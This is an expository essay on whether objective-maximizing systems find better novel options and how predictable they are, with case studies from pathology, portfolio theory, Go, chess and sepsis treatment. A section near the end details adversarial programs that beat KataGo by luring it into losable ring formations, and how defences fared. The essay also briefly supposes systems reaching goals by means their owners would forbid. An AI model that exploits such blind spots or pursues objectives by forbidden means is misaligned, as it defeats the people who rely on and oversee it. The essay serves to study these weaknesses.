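# Novel solutions and predictability in algorithmic decision-making

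## Why a system without rules of thumb may choose better, and why its choices are hard to foresee

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer systems to make or recommend choices that people once made alone, such as which drug a patient gets, who goes free before trial or what a seller charges. Early systems of this kind followed rules that experts had written down. Many later ones search for the choice that maximizes an objective, a quantity chosen by their builders, such as the share of patients who survive. The search isn't required to stay close to what experts do, so it sometimes finds a novel option, one that people with the same task would rarely or never choose. An example is the 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Bad novel options do more harm in medicine, criminal justice or war than in a board game, because they can take away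 people's lives or liberty. It therefore matters whether novel options really are better than what people choose, and whether anyone can foresee, explain or take responsibility for them.

### Searching without conventional wisdom

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer traced the novelty to a difference in how people and machines search. In his account, people under time pressure cannot analyse most of the information they have, so they rely on rules of thumb (heuristics), simple decision rules that ignore some of it, and they stop looking early. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing", which means settling for a satisfactory option instead of the best one. Someone who looks for a flat this way sets a maximum rent and a maximum commute and takes the first flat that meets both.

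A computer can examine many more options than a person can in the same time, without favouring the ones that experts prefer. If there are few enough possibilities, as in checkers on an eight-by-eight board, it may find the best choice. In larger problems, it may still find options that people never considered or that they rejected for something more intuitive. Scherer follows the statistician Nate Silver in attributing a chess program's strange but good moves to its calculating speed and lack of fixed ideas about how to play, rather than to creativity.

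Scherer concludes that designers intend their systems to be capable of unexpected solutions, even though they don't intend any particular one. They have a commercial reason to build systems this way, because unexpected solutions are a large part of what makes the systems worth buying. Courts therefore face an awkward question about intent when one of these solutions does harm.

The argument is a good explanation of why a machine's options differ from a person's, but it is a reason to expect better options only if the objective captures what matters and the system can judge accurately how each option scores. Chess meets both conditions, because the rules define winning and a program can play out the consequences of a move. Scherer's other example is from medicine, where both conditions are less likely to hold.

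Since 1928 pathologists have graded breast tumours by whether the cancer cells form tubes, how irregular their nuclei are, and how often they divide. In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011) built a program, C-Path, that did not start from these features. It divided each microscope image into small patches of even appearance and located the nuclei. It learned to tell epithelium (the layer of cells in which the cancer arises) from stroma (the supporting tissue around it) using patches that a pathologist had labelled in 158 images, and was 89% accurate on new patches. It then computed 6,642 measurements for each image, including sizes, textures, and the distances and borders between different kinds of cell. A statistical method related these measurements to one outcome, survival at five years,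 and kept only the few that were useful.

The team trained the model on 248 patients of the Netherlands Cancer Institute and tested it on patients of Vancouver General Hospital, leaving out 42 of the 328 there whose images had helped train the tissue classifier. In both hospitals, patients the model rated high-risk died sooner, and the score helped predict survival even after accounting for age, lymph-node status, tumour size and grade. Eleven measurements were robust when the team resampled the Dutch data, eight from the epithelium and three from the stroma. The three stromal measurements alone separated the Vancouver patients by survival about as well as the full model did, and more clearly than the eight epithelial ones (p = 0.004 against p = 0.02; a smaller value makes chance a less likely explanation).

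Scherer somewhat overstated the case in writing that this result was at odds with common sense and prevailing medical thought. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work that had tied the stroma to prognosis, and one of their three stromal measurements registered inflammation, which researchers already suspected was relevant. The new finding was how much the visible structure of the stroma, which grading had ignored for some eighty years, could reveal about prognosis. The evidence was also thinner than Scherer's retelling suggests. Comparing two p-values from one group of 286 patients is a weak way to show that one kind of tissue is more informative than another. When the model assessed two tissue samples from the same patient separately, its predictions agreed in only 69% of cases. When the team trained the tissue classifier on Dutch images alone, the model no longer separated the Vancouver patients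 to a statistically significant degree.

Later work has supported the weaker half of the claim, that the stroma matters. In *A population-level computational histologic signature for invasive breast cancer prognosis*, Amgad, Hodge and colleagues (2023) built a newer scoring system on a large American cohort and tested it on others. It predicted survival better than pathologists' grades did, largely because of stromal and immune features. The most influential image feature was the density of fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue, followed closely by the density of cancer cells. Variation in the staining of the stroma, which is similar to C-Path's leading stromal measurement, came third. A version restricted to the epithelium did worse than the full system in two cohorts and about as well in one with more advanced cancers, but still beat manual grading. Neither the system nor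 the pathologists could sort patients by risk when they had triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that guide most drug treatment.

A simpler measure of the stroma improved predictions much more in one type of breast cancer than across all patients. *Added value of the tumor-stroma ratio to the PREDICT model* (Hagenaars, Hueting and colleagues, 2026) tested PREDICT, an online tool that doctors use to estimate survival, with the share of stroma in the tumour added, as scored by eye by trained observers. Accuracy was measured by how reliably the model gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Across 1,770 patients, the five-year figure rose only from 75.2 to 75.6, but in the 235 triple-negative cases it rose from 63.9 to 70.9. Even the direction of the effect seems to depend on the tumour. C-Path linked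 inflamed stroma to worse survival, whereas in triple-negative cancer many immune cells in the stroma can mark a good prognosis, according to the review *Precision immuno-oncology in triple-negative breast cancer*. Another review, *Computer Vision for Predicting the Efficacy of Neoadjuvant Therapy in Breast Cancer*, notes that international protocols for assessing tumours and choosing treatment before surgery still leave the stroma out. So C-Path's wide search found something real that doctors had neglected, and fifteen years later they are still working out for which patients it is useful. C-Path also had an easier task than most systems that raise worries about novelty, because it estimated risks and did not choose treatments.

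### Predicting results without predicting actions

A system can be novel, unpredictable or opaque without being the other two, though people often complain about all three together. Predictability is how well an observer can say in advance what a system will do in a given situation. Explainability is how well someone can give a person a true and usable account of why the system made a choice. Accountability means that a person or body must justify a decision and bear its consequences.

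An office worker may be able to predict from long experience that a spam filter will block every message from one address without being able to explain why. With a lottery for school places, everybody understands the procedure but nobody can predict who will get in. Even when a formula recommends something no sane person would do, anyone who runs it with the same inputs can predict the recommendation exactly. Accountability doesn't depend on explanation, since a hospital director can be accountable for a machine that nobody in the building can explain. There may also be no one accountable for a fault, even when engineers can fully explain it.

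Predicting a system's actions is also different from predicting their result. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge observed that a writer cannot work out in detail what a character much cleverer than the writer would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, made a related point about chess. An amateur playing a grandmaster cannot foresee each move, because an amateur who could would play as well as the grandmaster. But the amateur can predict with great confidence who will win. Knowing the opponent's aim and skill lets the amateur predict the result, but almost none of the moves that lead to it.

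In chess only the result matters, but in most other settings the method matters too, since a system can reach its objective by means that its owners would have forbidden had they thought of them. Confidence in the results themselves usually rests on a record of past performance. How well anyone can use that record to predict results in other settings is partly a mathematical question. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an observer who sees everything a system does in one setting, the consequences, and the reward it pursues, but not its internal workings. They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of its surroundings, picks whatever this model rates best, and is right about the effects of its decisions in the setting where it is observed. All of this makes the observer's job easier than it would be in practice.

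Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients are at level 1. Overall, 40% of patients do well under A and 60% under B, so the system prescribes B. It then moves to patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that agree on every observation from the first setting. In one, B helps 80% of the new patients and A helps 20%. In the other, B helps 40% and A helps 80%. The observer cannot know which model the system has learned, and so cannot predict which treatment it will now prescribe.

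The trouble comes from the 60% of patients who were not at level 1 before. Nobody has seen how they respond once the second drug puts them there. Patients who were at level 1 and did well under B made up 40% of the total, so if none of the unseen patients would do well, B's success rate in the new setting is 40%. For A the corresponding group was 20%, and if all the unseen patients would do well, A's rate is 80%. Since B at its worst falls short of A at its best, A remains possible. In this simple case, where the system has no other information about the patient, the theorem says that the observer can rule A out exactly when

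P(good outcome and level 1, under B) > P(good outcome and level 1, under A) + P(not level 1, under A).

The last term determines the result in most cases. Suppose 90% of the original patients had been at level 1, and that 80% of the total were at level 1 and did well under B, compared with 30% under A. B's worst case would then be 80% and A's best case 40%, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose A. The more common the new circumstances were in the old setting, the more the observer can learn from the record.

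If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, no amount of data from the first setting can rule out any choice the system might make in the new one. Records from several settings narrow the range of possible choices, and data on the new patients or knowledge of which factors cause which can also narrow it. Some questions cannot be answered from any record of behaviour. For example, a common test of fairness is whether, under the system's own model, a person would fare equally well if they belonged to a different group. Every possible record is compatible with both a perfectly fair system and a very unfair one.

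These are worst cases over all the causal models that fit the data, and an actual system may be much more regular. To know that, an observer would need other evidence, from the system's internals or how its makers built it. The result matters most for systems that depart from established practice, because they tend to create circumstances for which there is little past data.

### The case for rules of thumb

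Scherer treats rules of thumb mainly as a limitation of the human brain. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his co-author Henry Brighton have argued that they are often the better method, for a statistical reason. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the squared bias, the variance, and noise that no method can remove. Bias is the error a method makes on average because its assumptions are too simple. Variance is how much its predictions would change if it had learned from a different sample of the same world. A flexible method that uses all the information has little bias, but with little data it fits chance patterns in its sample, so its variance is large. A crude rule has more bias but less variance, so it can predict more accurately when data are scarce and the world is noisy.

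Their best-known supporting case is the rule of dividing money equally among the available assets. The economist Harry Markowitz's theory instead derives the best division from each asset's expected return and from how the assets' returns vary together. Investors have to estimate these quantities from past prices. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), a draft of *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns, testing each model only on months not used to estimate it. None of the 14 was consistently better on either return relative to risk or the amount of trading needed.

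DeMiguel and colleagues show the mechanism with two identical assets, each with a true expected return of 8%, so the right division is half and half. Suppose an analyst mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%. Because the two move almost in step, buying the first and selling the second short appears to offer a nearly riskless profit. The optimiser therefore puts 635% of the investor's wealth into the first asset and pays for it by shorting the second by 535%. An error of one percentage point has produced an option that no human adviser would propose. The team calculated that the basic optimising model would need more than 3,000 months of data before it could be expected to beat equal division for a portfolio of 25 assets. For 50 assets it would need more than 6,000 months, or 500 years, while investors typically use five or ten years of data.

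Gigerenzer has used this finding to promote simple rules, but the blogger Jason Collins warns in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research behind it is less clear-cut. DeMiguel and colleagues wrote that they meant equal division as a benchmark, not a recommendation. They also wrote that optimisation should do better when the record is long, the assets are few, and the best portfolio really is much better than the equal one.

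Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2023. No strategy beat equal division on every dataset, but more of them beat it on some. The paper measures performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility. On a set of American industry portfolios, the mix that the basic Markowitz model chose in advance had a ratio of 0.06, compared with 0.22 for equal division and 0.55 for the best mix in hindsight. On a set of 24 portfolios that included groups of shares sorted by company size and valuation, the model had a ratio of 0.42 and equal division 0.19. A rule of thumb is therefore not a safe default either. Which method does better depends on how much could be gained by departing from equal division and how accurately that gain can be estimated beforehand.

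### The optimizer's curse

Estimation error also does damage when a system compares many options and picks the one that looks best. The option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error happened to be favourable, so it tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates err by a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

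The curse can also make a decision-maker choose wrongly. Suppose a familiar option is worth 50, and long experience has made that figure reliable. A system also considers 100 novel options. Each is truly worth 45, but the system estimates each value with a standard error of 10. About 31 of the 100 will look better than the familiar option by luck alone. The highest estimate will average about 70. The system picks that option, expects a gain of 20 over the familiar choice, and takes a loss of 5. Searching more widely makes the illusion larger:

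| Novel options examined, each truly worth 45 | Average of the highest estimate | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 15 |
| 100 | 70 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 77 | 32 |

This result is a problem for Scherer's argument, because he counts the ability to look at more options as the machine's advantage. But the example is deliberately harsh, since all the novel options are equally mediocre. Suppose instead that their true values are normally distributed around 45 with a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking one will then have an estimate of about 80 and a true value of about 63. It falls short of its estimate but is still much better than the familiar option. With a standard deviation of 5, the figures are about 73 and 51, and the advantage over the familiar option nearly disappears. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of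 the original paper's simulated numbers, but the pattern remained that the further apart the options' true values are, the smaller the expected disappointment.

To correct for this, Smith and Winkler proposed pulling each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, and pulling noisier estimates further. In the harsh example, an analyst who knew that novel options of this kind are worth about 45 would almost entirely discount the estimate of 70 and keep the familiar option. This method needs a sensible prior expectation, and there may be little to base one on for options that nobody has tried. Expert practice is one source. If experienced people have long avoided an option, that is some evidence about its value, though weak if they never considered it.

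### Novelty and success in machine-learning competitions

In contests on the website Kaggle, entrants build models to predict some outcome from data. Every entry gets a score and thousands of human solutions are public, so novelty and success can be measured separately. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran AI agents on ten of these contests. The agents were large language models (systems trained on text) with tools for writing and running code. For each agent solution, the researchers retrieved the most similar human ones from a pool of 877 to 3,747 per contest and had GPT-5 rate how different the agent's approach was on a scale from 0 to 4. On a related measure, novelty relative to the agent's own earlier attempts, GPT-5's ratings agreed fairly well with those of three human annotators (a correlation of 0.73).

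Agents running on GPT-5 averaged 1.42 for novelty, nearly double the 0.74 of human gold medallists, but only 21% of their runs reached the level of any medal. Among humans, higher medals went with more novel solutions, with silver medallists averaging 0.52 and bronze medallists 0.29. Solutions written for a different contest scored 2.39 on the same scale, so the agents' novelty was not just irrelevance. But an agent's score was no more likely to improve when it changed its approach more between attempts. Bhushan and colleagues examined 92 attempts that were among the most novel and also among the least successful. In 87% of them the agent kept refining the same approach, and the typical gain was zero. One agent, working on photographs of diseased cassava leaves, found an approach unlike any human entry by its fourth attempt and then got the same accuracy six times in a row.

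The averages make the comparison look fairer than it is. The human sample includes only medallists, whereas the agents' average includes failed runs. The human solutions also date from after each contest closed, when the medallists could study everyone else's. A fairer test would compare the novelty of the agents' medal-winning runs with that of their losing ones. GPT-5 is also a 2025 model, and Bhushan and colleagues mention a newer result, OpenAI's August 2026 report that an internal model had made substantial progress on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a proof settles whether an answer is correct.

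## Go and chess: moves that experts would not have played

Board games provide the clearest evidence that a novel option can beat an expert's choice, since every game has a result and players have kept records for decades. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. Stones stay in place unless the opponent captures them by filling the last empty point beside a stone or connected group. Nobody can work through all the possible games, so strong players rely on principles they learn from an early age.

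In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away, as Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2026).

### How AlphaGo came to play move 37

AlphaGo had two neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting many numbers. The policy network gave every possible move a probability, and the value network estimated who would win from a given position. According to Google DeepMind, the program first learned how people play by training on thousands of expert games. It then played thousands of games against versions of itself and improved through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions lead to good results.

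To choose a move, AlphaGo simulated many continuations, one after another. Each simulation started with the move that had the highest score at that point, under a rule that in simplified form is

score = average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

The average result comes from the positions reached in earlier simulations of the move. P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, N is the number of simulations so far, n is the number of those that began with the move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that sends the search first to moves that people like, and the bonus for each move shrinks as the search examines that move.

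Suppose c is 5 and the policy network gives a natural move a probability of 30% and a strange one 0.01%. After 100 simulations, 80 of them on the natural move, the two bonuses are 0.19 and 0.005, so the search does not try the strange move. After 10,000 simulations, 8,000 of them on the natural move, its bonus has fallen to 0.02 while the strange move's has risen to 0.05. If the two moves otherwise look equally good, the search now tries the strange one. If the strange move leads to promising positions, its average rises and it gets more simulations. AlphaGo finally plays the move it has simulated most often. The search therefore starts with moves that humans tend to play, but with enough time the program's choice depends on the estimated results.

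On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board to play on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally against one of Lee's stones. Players learn to avoid such a move so early in a game because the opponent can reply by taking solid territory along the fourth line. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes Cade Metz's report in *Wired* that the commentators could not begin to judge the move. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo some months earlier, said that he had never seen a human play it. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the program's developers recall that some players suspected the operator had misplaced the stone. Google used AlphaGo's data to put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

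The search could overrule such a low probability because the program's judgement of positions came partly from games that no human had played. As *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) points out, self-play gave AlphaGo values that were not in the human games. But a text in a Google Arts & Culture online exhibition overstates this when it describes the program's decisions as "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play". AlphaGo had started from human games, and a model of human play still guided its search.

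AlphaGo won the game, but one win is weak evidence that a particular move was good. Better evidence is that professionals were experimenting with early fifth-line plays within months, according to *Language Has Two Parameters*. People can also find such moves without a machine. Lee's 78th move turned the fourth game, the only one AlphaGo lost, and Google gives it the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being a human's choice. AlphaGo may have overlooked the move because, by the rule above, its search also spends little time on replies that people rarely make.

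### Learning without human games

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go from self-play alone, and AlphaZero extended the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). These programs start by playing almost at random. The policy network now learns to predict the move that the program's own search will choose, instead of a human's move. The value network learns to predict who will win the self-play game. A better policy network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to imitate.

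Human games turned out to be unnecessary for training strong Go programs. ELF OpenGo, which was trained without them, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo, a freely available program from 2019 that uses a similar method, is even stronger.

Much of what these programs learned was nevertheless familiar. In *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, describes how AlphaGo Zero discovered the corner patterns that human players learn during its 40 days of training. It then moved on to variations that people hadn't known, some of which professionals now study and play. In chess, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many close matches between human concepts and the network's internal representations, though the network had never seen a human game. Because programs can rediscover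 so much expert practice without learning from human games, there is good evidence that most of that practice was sound. The remaining differences are also more interesting, since ignorance of the human patterns can't explain them.

AlphaGo's policy network, which was first trained on human games, could estimate how unlikely a person was to play move 37. AlphaZero trained without human games, and its policy network predicts AlphaZero's own moves, so its probabilities don't measure how strange a move would look to an expert. Anyone who wants advance warning that the program will depart from human practice needs a separate model of human play.

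### Professional play after AlphaGo

If the programs' novel moves are better, people who study them should improve. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo found its preferred move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. This took 10,000 simulated game patterns for each move, or 58 billion in all. A move's quality is 100 minus the number of percentage points by which its chance of winning falls below that of KataGo's move. For example, if the chance is 52% after KataGo's move and 49% after the human's, the human's move scores 97.

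The team measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. They considered a game more novel the earlier this move came. More than half of these moves came before move 10, and 99% of games had one by move 21. So a novel move in this sense may be quite ordinary, unlike move 37.

The quality of human play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before then, novel moves scored 0.61 points below known ones on average, allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, average scores rose by 0.60 points for known moves and 1.11 points for novel ones, reducing the gap to 0.09. On these figures, novel moves still scored slightly lower, although Scientific American's *AI's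 Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that novel moves had overtaken known ones.

An obvious rival explanation is that professionals memorised the machines' openings. Shin and colleagues tested it in five ways:

- About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the team removed them, the quality of the rest still rose.
- Quality rose in moves 21 to 50 as well, by which point almost every game is in a position that nobody has seen before.
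- It also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be of no use.
- Novel moves came earlier even when the team counted only those that differed from KataGo's choice.
- Adding 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database, dated just before the change, left the trend in novelty almost the same.

Together these results make pure memorisation unlikely, but some are weak evidence on their own. Professionals trained with several programs, so a move that differs from KataGo's choice may come from another engine, or be KataGo's second suggestion. The 600,000 added moves are also a small sample of what players could have seen at home. A professional can think of a new move, check it with a program and play it the next day. That would raise both novelty and quality even if no one had memorised an opening or learned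 to judge positions as the program does.

The data are stronger evidence that AI improved professional play than that it did so by encouraging novelty. The quality of play rose abruptly after more than six decades of little change, and AI is the only obvious cause that arrived at about the same time. But better play could have led to more novelty, because players who understand the game better can safely leave the known sequences sooner. Shin and colleagues list the causal chain as a question for further research. The study also measures quality with KataGo, so players may score somewhat higher merely for adopting the style of AI programs like it.

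Newer work complicates the timing. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They repeatedly added a random stone to a position and recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would control each area changed. Tension is high when many areas are linked, so one move can affect several at once. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high. Professionals are now close to the engines on this measure.

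Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise with Crazy Stone and other programs of that period. This is hard to accept because, by Plaat's account, Go programs stayed at the level of strong amateurs for years before AlphaGo, so professionals would have had little to learn from them. Part of the change in style may therefore have had other causes. A general increase in skill is unlikely to be one of them, since higher-ranked players have less tension in their games than lower-ranked ones. Cerioli and colleagues also find that human error rates climb through the middle of the game as unresolved fights accumulate, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. Human players have thus adopted positions that engines handle better than they do. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that openings changed fastest just after AlphaGo and then settled down, and that players converged on fewer patterns,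 so the burst of novelty may have been a move from one set of conventions to another.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go professionals had to work out for themselves why the programs chose their moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract the reasons for such choices from the chess version of AlphaZero and teach them to people. They started from positions where two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines its search had rejected.

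At every step of a line, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, z. The team looked for another list, v, that satisfied

v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at each step, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Among all the lists that satisfied this, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. The result stands for something that the chosen plan has more of than the rejected ones. (The team reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero was avoiding.) Schut and colleagues call this a concept, and it comes without a name or a description.

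To find out which candidate concepts could be taught, the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce each remaining concept more accurately than patterns from human games could, and this removed 27.1% of those left.

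Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
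| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from practice, easier puzzles in the second test, or learning to expect odd answers. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which is a reasonable description because it included only four people and roughly a hundred answers.

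One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster made the natural move, developing a bishop to a square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square that the grandmaster had picked. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which justified a detour that seems to waste a move. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn's advance.

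A chess player can follow that explanation, and it is true of this position. But the researchers could not state in words what the position had in common with the others that illustrate the same concept. They taught the concept through examples, and the players who learned part of it were among the best in the world. This is a limited form of explainability. Someone with the expertise and time can learn to anticipate more of the program's choices, but a person who only has to approve or contest one of them would gain little from a set of puzzles. The study also gives no information about the concepts that failed the teaching test, some of which may matter to how AlphaZero plays.

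### Beating KataGo with bad Go

By 2022, professionals had been training with KataGo for three years, and its record gave them good reason to trust it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond in any position. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

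The first attacker got KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it. The second attacker got around that rule. It led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounded the ring until it could capture the whole group. This attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, where KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% at ten million, which would take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

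The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned its method by studying its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. During these attacks, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

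KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds of training against successively improved attackers. The other replaced the usual type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Each time, the team trained new attackers against the defended program:

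| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | KataGo-style program's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | A different ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same | A "gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| More such positions (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds against attackers | A ring with a small group inside | 42% | 65,536 |
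| The same | A long, loose ring | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

In the "gift" attack, which was new in kind, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The defences had some success. The long, loose ring won only 4% of games once the program ran 4,096 simulations per move, and the attacker of the December 2023 version won only 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary. Yet the programs had to learn each variant of the ring separately, while people find them all about equally easy to deal with. With the type of network ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never have to learn how to respond to a ring.

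Move 37 and the ring attack both came from searches for winning moves, with no requirement that the moves resemble good human play. Move 37 was an option that experts had undervalued. The ring attack is a way of playing that every expert would rightly call bad, yet it beats the strongest program available. A record of wins against ordinary opponents could not have revealed this weakness, because ordinary opponents don't play that way. When a superhuman program's evaluation of a position differs from a human's, the program is nearly always right, but its stated confidence does not identify the exceptions.

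### Why games favour novel options

Games still suit this kind of search better than almost anything else. The rules of chess and Go are fixed, define what counts as winning, and let a program play out the consequences of its moves.

Go and chess programs can practice almost without limit. KataGo trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one powerful graphics processor, repeatedly playing out its own ideas to see whether they won. This self-play strongly counters the optimizer's curse, because a move that only looked good soon starts to lose games. However, the attackers discovered that it offers no such protection in positions that self-play does not reach.

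Failure in these games also does no harm. If move 37 had been a blunder, DeepMind would have lost one game of an exhibition match. When the researchers published their attack on KataGo, its developer could add the losing positions to the training data and let the program keep losing games until it learned from them.

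## Sepsis: treatment advice that departs from what doctors do

A Go program can learn by losing thousands of games, but no hospital would let a program learn by trial and error on patients. Researchers who use computers to look for better treatments therefore usually start from records of what doctors have already done. The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure stays dangerously low even after treatment with fluids. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

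Doctors raise blood pressure mainly by giving fluid through a vein or by giving vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs and other tissues, and high doses of norepinephrine can disturb the heart's rhythm or its blood supply. The traditional rule is to give fluid first, usually at least 30 ml per kilogram of body weight, and to add a vasopressor if the pressure is still too low. Practice varies enormously between doctors, and guidelines recommend that amount of fluid only weakly and don't specify when to start vasopressors. Conventional practice is therefore easier to improve on here than in Go, where players had tested their principles in countless games.

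### How the AI Clinician learned to prescribe

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to derive a dosing policy from hospital records. They trained the system on 80% of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital, used the other 20% to choose between versions, and tested the chosen version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units.

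The team divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, called states. For each state, the system could choose from 25 treatments, which combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The fluid levels over four hours were none, up to 50 ml, 50 to 180 ml, 180 to 530 ml, and more than 530 ml.

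The objective was survival for 90 days. The system received a reward of 100 at the end of the record if the patient survived, −100 if the patient died, and nothing before that. The team counted how often patients in each state who got each treatment moved on to every other state. From these counts the program could calculate

value of a treatment = sum over next states of [probability of the state × (reward + 0.99 × value of the state)].

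If a treatment takes half the patients to a state worth 60 and half to a state worth 20, with no reward yet, the treatment is worth 0.99 × 40 = 39.6. The value of a state depends on which treatments follow, so the program kept recalculating until it could not raise any value by changing a treatment.

On average, the resulting policy advised less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time if doctors had followed the advice. When the vasopressor dose doctors gave differed from the advised dose, it was lower in 75% of cases.

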